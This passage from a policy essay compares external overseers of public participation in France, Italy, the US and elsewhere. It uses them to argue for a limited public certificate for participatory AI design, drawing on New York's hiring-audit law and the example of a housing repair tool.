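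Owners whose projects fall outside the commission's oversight may still have a duty to consult the public. The CNDP points out that the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty, gives people a right to take part in environmental decisions. France's highest administrative court ruled in 2021 that people can rely on this right when challenging a project's approval. A data centre's opponents could therefore ask a judge to decide whether skipping early consultation was lawful. A lawsuit offers some protection, but it comes after the permit, so it is a poor substitute for having a guarantor beforehand.

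### Emilia-Romagna: certifying the plan

The closest precedent for certifying participation is in Emilia-Romagna, in northern Italy, where a regional guarantor certifies the quality of participatory projects under a 2018 law. The guarantor is a senior official of the regional assembly, appointed by its president, according to Regione Emilia-Romagna.

A council or association that wants a regional grant for a participatory project has to get the certificate first. Projects that don't want a grant can also apply for one. The 2019 funding call required projects, among other things, to seek out the social groups in the area, whether or not they had formed an organisation. An assessor who applied that requirement to the repair tool could reject a plan that invited only the tenants' associations.

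The guarantor has some control over timing too. Under the 2019 call, a project could last no more than 12 months, and organisers who wanted an extension of up to 60 days had to show the guarantor that they had run into real difficulties. This prevents organisers from prolonging a process until opponents give up, but not from ending it too soon. The law also has an article on suspending technical acts, which is meant to keep an authority from settling a question while people are still discussing it.

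The certificate is issued before the first meeting, so it can only show that the plan is good. Finding out whether participants had influenced anything would require a second inspection at the end.

The guarantor's independence is also limited. When the law was new, the guarantor was the assembly's director general, according to Draghetti's (2018) slides, *I principi e gli obiettivi della nuova legge regionale sulla partecipazione*. An official in that post is reasonably independent of a town planning a new square, but much less independent of the region. The guarantor also helps organisers design their projects, and may then have to judge a plan that follows the guarantor's own advice. For small towns without experienced staff, this help may well matter more than a stricter separation between advising and judging.

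The law also set up a technical panel, which the guarantor chairs. Tonanzi (2019), in *Emilia-Romagna e partecipazione*, notes that the 2018 law ended the chair's power to break tied votes. Few places have copied the model. In 2018 only three Italian regions, including Tuscany and Puglia, had a law specifically about participation.

### Ethics boards: the power to say no

Research ethics boards have much stronger powers than either guarantor. In the United States, a board must approve most federally funded research on people before it starts. It can demand changes, refuse approval or halt a study that is causing unexpected harm. The institution's managers can block a study the board has approved but can't overrule a rejection.

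Each board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one from outside the institution. These rules make the board a little more independent, but the institution still appoints it, and most members usually work there. Some researchers instead use commercial boards, which charge for each review.

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested how easily that system could fail. It invented a medical device company and submitted a proposed study of a gel that surgeons would pour into patients' abdomens. One commercial board approved the study, although two others had rejected it. This showed that an applicant could try different boards until one approved, but a single test can't establish how common such failures are.

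Boards also reach different decisions on the same study, and researchers have found it difficult to measure how much harm the system prevents. It is easier to see how oversight can exclude the people it is meant to protect. In Kim and colleagues' recruitment study, ethics approval was one reason a researcher left out a stakeholder group.

The boards are a limited precedent mainly because they protect people who take part in research but don't ask whether those people had any say in it. A board reviewing the repair workshops would check whether tenants had consented and whether a landlord could find out what they had said, but not whether the office had changed the ranking. Under American rules, boards are even supposed to disregard the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, so the neighbour below the leak would fall outside the review.

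### Oversight that the company or a donor pays for

The Forest Stewardship Council, a non-profit that sets standards for forestry, requires companies to obtain *free, prior and informed consent* from Indigenous peoples for forestry work that affects their rights. People must properly understand the work and be able to refuse it, without pressure, before it begins. The Council leaves inspections to certification firms, which the companies hire. Auditors visit before the firm issues a certificate and at least once a year afterwards. A separate accreditation body checks the certification firms.

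Here the participants can say no on behalf of a whole community, which neither the French public nor the subjects of an ethics review can do. But their refusal mainly means that the company loses its label. Whether the company can still cut down the trees depends on national law and on how much its customers care about the certificate.

Auditors also have to establish who can consent for the community. An elected council may approve a road that families who hunt in the forest oppose. An auditor who visits for a few days and relies on the company's list of contacts could easily miss those families. The company can also replace an auditor who keeps finding problems, which creates a risk of lenient audits even if most auditors are honest. The accreditation body has to detect lenient audits from a distance.

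In 2011 Oregon's legislature created a commission to oversee the Citizens' Initiative Review, which the state tried to keep free of money from interested parties. In each review, about 20 voters, chosen by lottery to resemble the electorate, examine a measure on the state ballot. They question both campaigns and independent experts for several days and write a page of findings, which the state prints in its official voters' pamphlet. Former panellists and moderators sit on the commission alongside the governor's appointees.

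University researchers who studied the early reviews found that the panels' factual statements were largely accurate and that reading them improved voters' knowledge. But about half of voters didn't know the reviews existed. The commission depends on donations, so it can hold a review only when somebody pays for one. If the money runs out, a campaign can avoid scrutiny without having to capture the commission.

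### Lighter forms

A full-time overseer would be excessive for many projects. Citizens' assemblies often have an oversight committee instead, with members from different sides of the issue, who check that the briefing papers and speakers are balanced. Organisers hear objections while there is still time to add a speaker. But the organisers usually appoint the committee, so its value depends on whether they pick people who might criticise them. The repair project could ask the tenants' association and the landlords' association to name one member each.

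The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published guidelines in 2021 for evaluating processes such as citizens' assemblies. They divide an evaluation into three parts:

- whether the design was sound, including how organisers set the question and chose the participants
- how the discussion went, including whether participants had good information and a fair chance to speak
- whether the recommendations affected decisions

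The guidelines recommend an independent evaluator for larger processes and accept a participants' questionnaire for smaller ones. A questionnaire is cheap and can reveal a domineering chair, but it misses tenants who were never invited. Participants also can't know at the final workshop whether the office will act on their advice, so the evaluator would need to come back months later, as French guarantors do. Even then, the guidelines only help someone write a critical report, which the office could ignore.

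### What separates the stronger cases

The ethics board has the most power over an individual project, but the French commission is better protected from the organisations it oversees. The commission's method of payment, under which project owners can bear most of the cost of participation without paying the person who judges it, seems the easiest feature to copy.

The stronger overseers also step in before important decisions are made. Emilia-Romagna's guarantor can send back a plan that invites only a narrow range of participants, and an ethics board can require a safer design. An auditor who arrives after a forest road has been built can only record that nobody asked for consent.

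The overseers have the least power at the end of the process. France requires the owner to give a reasoned reply, but the commission can do little about a bad one. Emilia-Romagna certifies only a plan, and Oregon can't make voters read the pamphlet. A public reply at least gives journalists and courts a text they can examine. Requiring the owner to reply again on the points the overseer found inadequate would be a modest improvement, and would leave the final decision with the owner.

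These precedents are less useful for deciding how many rounds are enough. France and Emilia-Romagna mostly use time limits, which have the same weakness as a fixed number of rounds.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

French law mainly identifies important projects by their size, such as the length of a railway or the cost of a port. Those measures don't suit software. The repair tool might cost less than a public debate and still affect every tenant in a city. A body overseeing AI would need to select projects by how many people a system affects and how badly, which is harder to establish before anyone has built it.

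A reactor also has a location, so its neighbours are easy to find even when they live abroad. The debate at Fessenheim, close to the Rhine, included people from the German side. But the repair tool's vendor could train a model in one country and sell it in 20 others. The French commission could not order a foreign developer to hold a debate about a model, although a French law could require the organisations using it in France to hold one.

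People scattered across countries can still take part. In 2025 the CNDP advised an assembly representing French citizens abroad on a consultation about their social security. The consultation included 12 public meetings, mostly online, and a panel of 44 people chosen from 237 applicants. The panel reduced 462 proposals to a shortlist, from which a larger group of applicants picked 36 priorities. But these people shared a nationality and already had an assembly representing them. People in a dozen countries who have been rejected by a hiring model have neither, and many don't know that a model was involved.

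The supply chain is another difficulty, and French industry already faces a similar one. The commission reports that some consultations cover only one part of a larger industrial process, which can confuse the public. When several companies proposed about ten plants for making synthetic aviation fuel, the commission had them fill in a common table of data and organised two round tables on the national issues, for use in all the local consultations. An AI overseer could do the same for a general-purpose model, much like the shared testing that Suresh and colleagues propose.

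The hardest difference to address is that AI systems keep changing after launch. A French guarantor's work ends when the public inquiry opens, because by then the project is largely fixed. Ethics boards have a more suitable rule, which requires researchers to get approval before changing a study, except to remove an immediate danger. But neither an ethics board nor the tenants' panel could review every monthly software update.

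Even France's limited follow-up has become a burden. Of the 182 procedures under way in 2025, 89 were continuing consultations on projects that had already been through a first round. These often last for years, so they accumulate, and the commission says the resulting overspending is hard to predict. An AI overseer that followed each system for its whole life would accumulate cases even faster, unless most updates were exempt from review.

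## Should an external body certify participatory AI design?

Certification would take less work than monitoring every AI system throughout its life, because the outside body would return only when a certificate expired or something went wrong. It seems worth doing for systems that people can't avoid, such as the repair tool. But most of the objections have some merit, and they limit what the body should claim in a certificate.

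### The case for a certificate

Two housing offices could announce that they designed their repair tool with tenants, even if one let tenants rewrite the ranking and the other only showed them slides. A tenant who attended neither process couldn't tell which office was *participation-washing*, or claiming participation when participants had little or no influence. Corsi, Melis and colleagues, in *From inclusion to illusion*, suggest that claiming to be participatory can work as branding, much as companies use ethical language to win customers' confidence. Van Geuns (2025), in *Beyond the Façade*, complains that people count the stakeholders an organisation consulted but don't check whether their input had any effect.

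Outsiders would struggle to learn how even serious projects handled participation. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) examined the public documents of four urban AI projects, including some of Mushkani's own. Three projects explained how they recruited participants, but only one gave its terms of payment. None fully documented which contributions led to which changes.

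A second argument is that process owners currently judge themselves. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) compares the developer to a benevolent dictator. If the housing office can drop a tenant from the panel or decide that a suggestion is irrelevant, the tenants depend on its goodwill even when it treats them well. A certifier would make it harder for the office to break its own rules unnoticed, though it wouldn't give the tenants a vote.

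A shared standard could also reward good work. A vendor that pays for interpreters and evening workshops has higher costs than one that just puts tenants' photographs on its website, and a city that can't tell them apart will probably buy the cheaper tool. Maas and Moreno Inglés describe a similar problem with voluntary ethics guidelines, where each company does best by not cooperating, though all would be better off if they all cooperated. A city could change this by asking for a certificate in its tenders, but if buyers ignored the certificate, it would only add to the careful vendor's costs.

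### What happened when New York required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 gives some idea of how outside checks on AI work, although it covers bias and not participation. Employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. The employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

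The auditor's main figure is the *impact ratio*. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tool. For example, the law covers a tool if the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. The students may also have missed some audits, since the city keeps no central register. Wright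 and colleagues use "null compliance" to describe this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Employers may even be safer not publishing their audits. Wright and colleagues calculate that fines for ignoring the law come to at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost far more, and a published audit could help the plaintiff. A participation certificate might create a similar problem. If the housing office publishes a tenant's warning and ignores it, it creates evidence that it knew about the danger.

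The audits that employers did publish were often weak. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed 116 of them, from 44 reports published by early November 2024. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Such gaps can change the result. If the example above had 20 more applicants of unknown sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40 in 120 and their ratio would fall to 0.67. If all were women whom it advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.

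Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. An assessor of the repair workshops would have a similar problem with tenants who never came, and wouldn't know how many of them had something to say.

Some auditors had tested tools on randomly generated scores. Others had pooled several employers' data, so an employer could publish an audit that contained little or none of its own data. Part of the problem is that the rules leave a lot open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors have to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret that evidence. A participation assessor would have even more to work out, because there is no agreed measure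 of participants' influence.

The city didn't catch many of these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. City staff had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The review only covered the period through June 2025, so it can't show whether enforcement has improved since.

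New York's experience is evidence against weak schemes more than against outside checks in general. Employers could decide whether the law applied to them, choose the auditor and pick where to post the result, and the regulator rarely looked closely. A participation scheme with the same features would probably do worse, because participants' influence is harder to measure than a selection rate.

### Which certifiers people prefer

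In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch ran an experiment with 404 people in the UK. They told each participant about one type of certifier and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they would approve of it for eight uses of AI, including allocating social housing.

| Certifier | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Government institution | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
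| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

The government did significantly better than the commercial certifier and the company itself, but not significantly better than the non-governmental organisation. This is somewhat surprising because Blösser and Weihrauch chose the UK partly for its low trust in government. An international survey they cite also found that governments were among the institutions people trusted least to develop and govern AI. Perhaps people think governments are better suited to checking AI systems than to building them.

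The averages don't show that approval differed between certifiers for health and safety uses but not for the social uses, housing and pensions. A housing office therefore can't assume that tenants would prefer a government certificate for the repair tool, especially if they see the office and the certifier as parts of the same government.

People also approved of commercial certifiers and self-certification about equally. They may not have understood the difference, or may have thought a for-profit certifier is no more independent than the company. Either way, the words "independently certified" might not impress them much.

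The experiment measured approval of certifiers, so it can't show whether a label makes people trust a system more, or whether that added trust would be justified. A label that raised trust in a badly run process would make participation-washing more effective.

### Choosing, counting and paying

A certifier also faces the boundary problem, because it has to decide which groups a project should have involved. Someone has to make that choice, and a certifier is better placed than the housing office because it can write its rules before it knows who will object to a particular tool, and it has no launch date to meet. Maas and Moreno Inglés doubt that a law could list the right groups for every system. They suggest that the law should instead require an independent party with special training to join each design process, advise on whom to include and check that developers take the input into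 account. A certifier could similarly check that someone independent drew up the list of groups and that people left off it could challenge it. The adviser and the certifier should be different people, to avoid the conflict that Emilia-Romagna's guarantor faces.

Certifiers may also reward whatever is easy to document. An office that holds 12 well-minuted workshops and changes nothing may look better to them than one that holds three and rewrites the ranking. Mushkani warns of "performative compliance", where organisations concentrate on filling in fields instead of sharing power. Assessors can reduce this by interviewing participants, including some who left, and by reading the requests the office rejected. An office could still fake influence by leaving an obvious mistake in its first draft, letting the tenants correct it, and reporting the correction as their achievement. Rejected requests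 are harder to fake, and they show where the office was unwilling to give way.

Certifiers may also go easy on clients who can take their business elsewhere. One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' data stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, but they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool in any respect. This is only suggestive, since clients may have kept failures private, but hiding failures would also be a problem. The remedy is to stop clients from choosing the assessor. Clients can pay the same fee into a common fund whatever the result, and the body that runs the fund can assign the assessor and publish refusals. France's public debate commission already pays its guarantors from its own budget.

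A certification fee that a large vendor could easily afford could be too much for a volunteer project. This would affect a large part of the field, since 39 of the 131 projects in Mushkani's atlas are community-led, more than in any other category. If cities required certificates from everyone, these groups could lose work to companies with compliance departments. They should be able to get a certificate free, and in most cases shouldn't need one, because people who run their own tool, such as a group of tenants, depend less on an outside owner's goodwill. The group's leaders can still ignore other tenants, so people should be able to complain about exempt projects too.

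### Systems that should not exist

Suppose a city buys software to choose which families to evict first, and a tenants' panel persuades the city to write kinder letters. The panel had influence, but a certificate would suggest that tenants had accepted the software. Van Geuns argues that the people a system harms need the power to halt it, and that an audit showing a system to be structurally racist should have the legal force to shut it down.

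A certifier could refuse to certify any project whose participants had no chance to recommend against building the system before the owner signed a contract. It could also publish their recommendation, so that an owner who went ahead anyway would have to do so openly. But the owner could still run the system without a certificate, so legislators have to ban any use that is unacceptable.

Maas and Moreno Inglés object more broadly that participation does little unless legal and economic power changes too. They want participation to have legal "teeth", including a duty on developers to involve stakeholders and show what they did with the input. They also point out that a few companies own most of the computing power and other assets needed to build AI. They suggest exploring alternatives such as platforms owned by their workers and users, or public ownership at the lowest workable level, from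 local to global.

They are right that a certificate wouldn't change who owns anything. If the vendor stopped supporting the repair tool, a certified panel of tenants could do no more about it than an uncertified one. But their proposals are compatible with outside checking, and they say it is most important that someone independent checks how developers use people's input. New ownership wouldn't remove the need for this, because a tenants' co-operative that owned the tool could still forget the neighbour below the leak.

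Maas and Moreno Inglés discuss Johannes Himmelreich's doubts about whether participation is worthwhile. He thinks it takes a lot of time and money and may lead to worse decisions. He says these drawbacks need a special justification, such as coercion, and that AI doesn't create new coercion. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can't opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts have built it into their work. This reply is convincing for a tenant who has only one housing office to call, but much less so for a photo filter that people can delete. Certification should therefore concentrate on systems people can't avoid.

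### A ledger of what participants changed

Mushkani's *Participation Ledger* is the most detailed alternative to a certificate. It is a shared record that connects each contribution to a change in the system and to a test that anyone with access can repeat. In the repair project it might work like this:

1. A tenant says that the tool ranks complaints in poor English too low. The ledger records this, along with how the office may use the contribution and what it will pay.
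2. The vendor changes the tool and links the change to the tenant's contribution.
3. The panel writes a test with 50 complaints, each in good and in poor English. The two versions of a complaint must end up within five places of each other.
4. The vendor runs the test on the tool before and after the change, then on every later version.
5. If a later version fails, a *steward*, such as the tenants' association, can issue a *voucher* that pauses the ranking until the vendor fixes it.
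6. If the test catches a fault, the people who contributed it earn credits, which the office can convert into payment.

The repeated test is the best part of the idea because it can show whether the tenants' change is still in place after last month's update, whereas a certificate describes a process that has already happened. Once someone has written the test, it also takes little effort to run.

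Mushkani lists several ways to abuse the ledger. The vendor could link only the convenient contributions, edit old entries, or pressure people into agreeing to broad reuse of their work. Contributors could submit poor tests to collect credits. Each entry carries a code calculated from its contents and can include the previous entry's code, so that changing an old entry visibly breaks the chain. Stewards can co-sign changes, or block a version from going live until it has a linked test.

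These measures protect only what someone entered in the ledger. A tenant who told a caseworker about a problem over the phone may not appear in it. Some concerns, such as the view that software shouldn't rank repairs, can't be turned into a test. The record could also endanger tenants if a landlord worked out who had complained. Mushkani allows pseudonyms and restricted access, but acknowledges that these make the record harder to check independently.

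The vouchers work only where an organisation has agreed to obey them, for example in its contract with the vendor. Mushkani has checked that sample entries fit the ledger's format, but has not reported using the ledger in a running public service. The ledger therefore needs a trial before any certifier relies on it.

### Publishing, signing and contesting

The standard in Mushkani's atlas is much less demanding. To be interpretable, a record should state the stage of the project at which people took part, which groups they came from, which decisions their input affected, and how. Mushkani calls this a minimum standard of documentation and says explicitly that it doesn't certify quality. The atlas instead grades the evidence for each project, with 98 projects receiving an A, eight a B and 25 a C.

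The atlas also keeps critics' notes separate from corrections, so a project can't remove a criticism by getting its own entry edited. This would be useful on any public register. But the atlas relies on public documents, most of them found through English- and German-language searches, so it could include a well-written false account and might never list a good local project that has no website.

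With *sign-off*, the housing office would end the process by writing an account of what tenants asked for and what it did. Each participant would say whether the account was fair, and those who disagreed could publish a minority report. The co-signing in Mushkani's ledger is similar, although a steward signs on behalf of others. Sign-off costs little and would quickly expose an office that had invented its tenants' support. However, tenants who rely on the office may be afraid to refuse, and people the office never invited would not be asked to sign. The office should also send the account to those who dropped out, and let people respond in confidence to someone outside the office.

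A *right to contest* can cover people who took no part in the design. Maas and Moreno Inglés would let participants challenge how developers used their input, and van Geuns would extend such rights to everyone the system affects. New York's Local Law 144 lacks these protections. Job seekers can't sue under it, and there is no formal way to challenge an employer who decides that the law doesn't apply. Rights to contest usually come into play late, though.

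| Check | What outsiders can learn | Who can act | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation Ledger | Which recorded contributions changed the tool, and whether the changes lasted | Stewards, if contracts allow it | Contributions that nobody recorded |
| Atlas | What the project has documented | Critics, by adding notes or disputes | No inspection of the process itself |
| Sign-off with minority reports | Whether participants think the owner's account is fair | Participants, if launch depends on their approval | People who were never invited |
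| Right to contest | How the owner answers a specific complaint | Participants or affected people, depending on the law | It often comes after the harm |
| Certificate | Whether an independent assessor believes the evidence | The certifier, by refusing or withdrawing it | The owner may go ahead without one |

These checks work better together. The ledger and the minority reports give an assessor evidence that the owner can't easily rewrite, and a right to contest gives people recourse if the assessor is wrong.

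### The design that best survives the objections

The best design is a public certificate that makes limited claims. In the repair project, the ombudsman can't issue it because that would mean assessing the ombudsman's own decisions about who sat on the panel, whether it had reached consensus and whether the design rounds could end. The city would need a separate certifier, ideally a national or regional one.

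| Question | Proposed answer |
|---|---|
| Who appoints the assessor? | A standing public body that neither builds nor buys AI systems, with some members nominated by tenants', workers' and disability groups |
| Who pays? | Process owners, through a common fund that charges according to how many people the system affects. Community-led projects pay nothing |
| What does the certificate attest? | That the owner followed rules it had published in advance, that named changes came from participants, and which affected groups the process failed to reach |
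| When does it expire? | After two years, or earlier if the system gets a new use or fails a participants' test and the owner doesn't fix it in time |
| Who can appeal? | The owner, any participant, and anyone the system affects, including people who were never invited |

The certificate should state that it doesn't cover whether the tool is safe or whether the city should use it. It should not have gold or silver levels, because they would encourage offices to collect points. A tenant would learn much more from a short list of what participants changed, what the owner refused and who was missing.

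The public body, not the owner, should decide which systems need a certificate. It could start with public services that people can't get elsewhere. If certification stayed voluntary, the offices with the worst workshops would not apply. A mandatory scheme would need a law and a regulator able to check compliance, and New York's experience suggests it may be harder to set up a capable regulator than to write a good law.

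Every application, refusal, expiry and withdrawal should go on one public register. In New York, some employers or auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. A register that marked a certificate as expired unless someone renewed it would make such gaps obvious.

Appeals should be free and be heard by people who had no part in the original decision. The appeal panel should be able to suspend the certificate or order another design round as a condition of keeping it. Tenants should be able to appeal by phone and in their own language, and the certifying body should regularly make test calls to check whether complaints get through.

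This design deals fairly well with lenient certifiers and with fees. It reduces the problem of checklists and makes the choice of stakeholders easier to challenge, but doesn't settle it. It does little about ownership, and a certificate will always make a system look somewhat more respectable. It would also cost more than the alternatives, and nobody has yet measured its benefit. A city that can't afford all of this should start with participants' sign-off, published minority reports and a right to contest, because tenants can use those even without a certifier.
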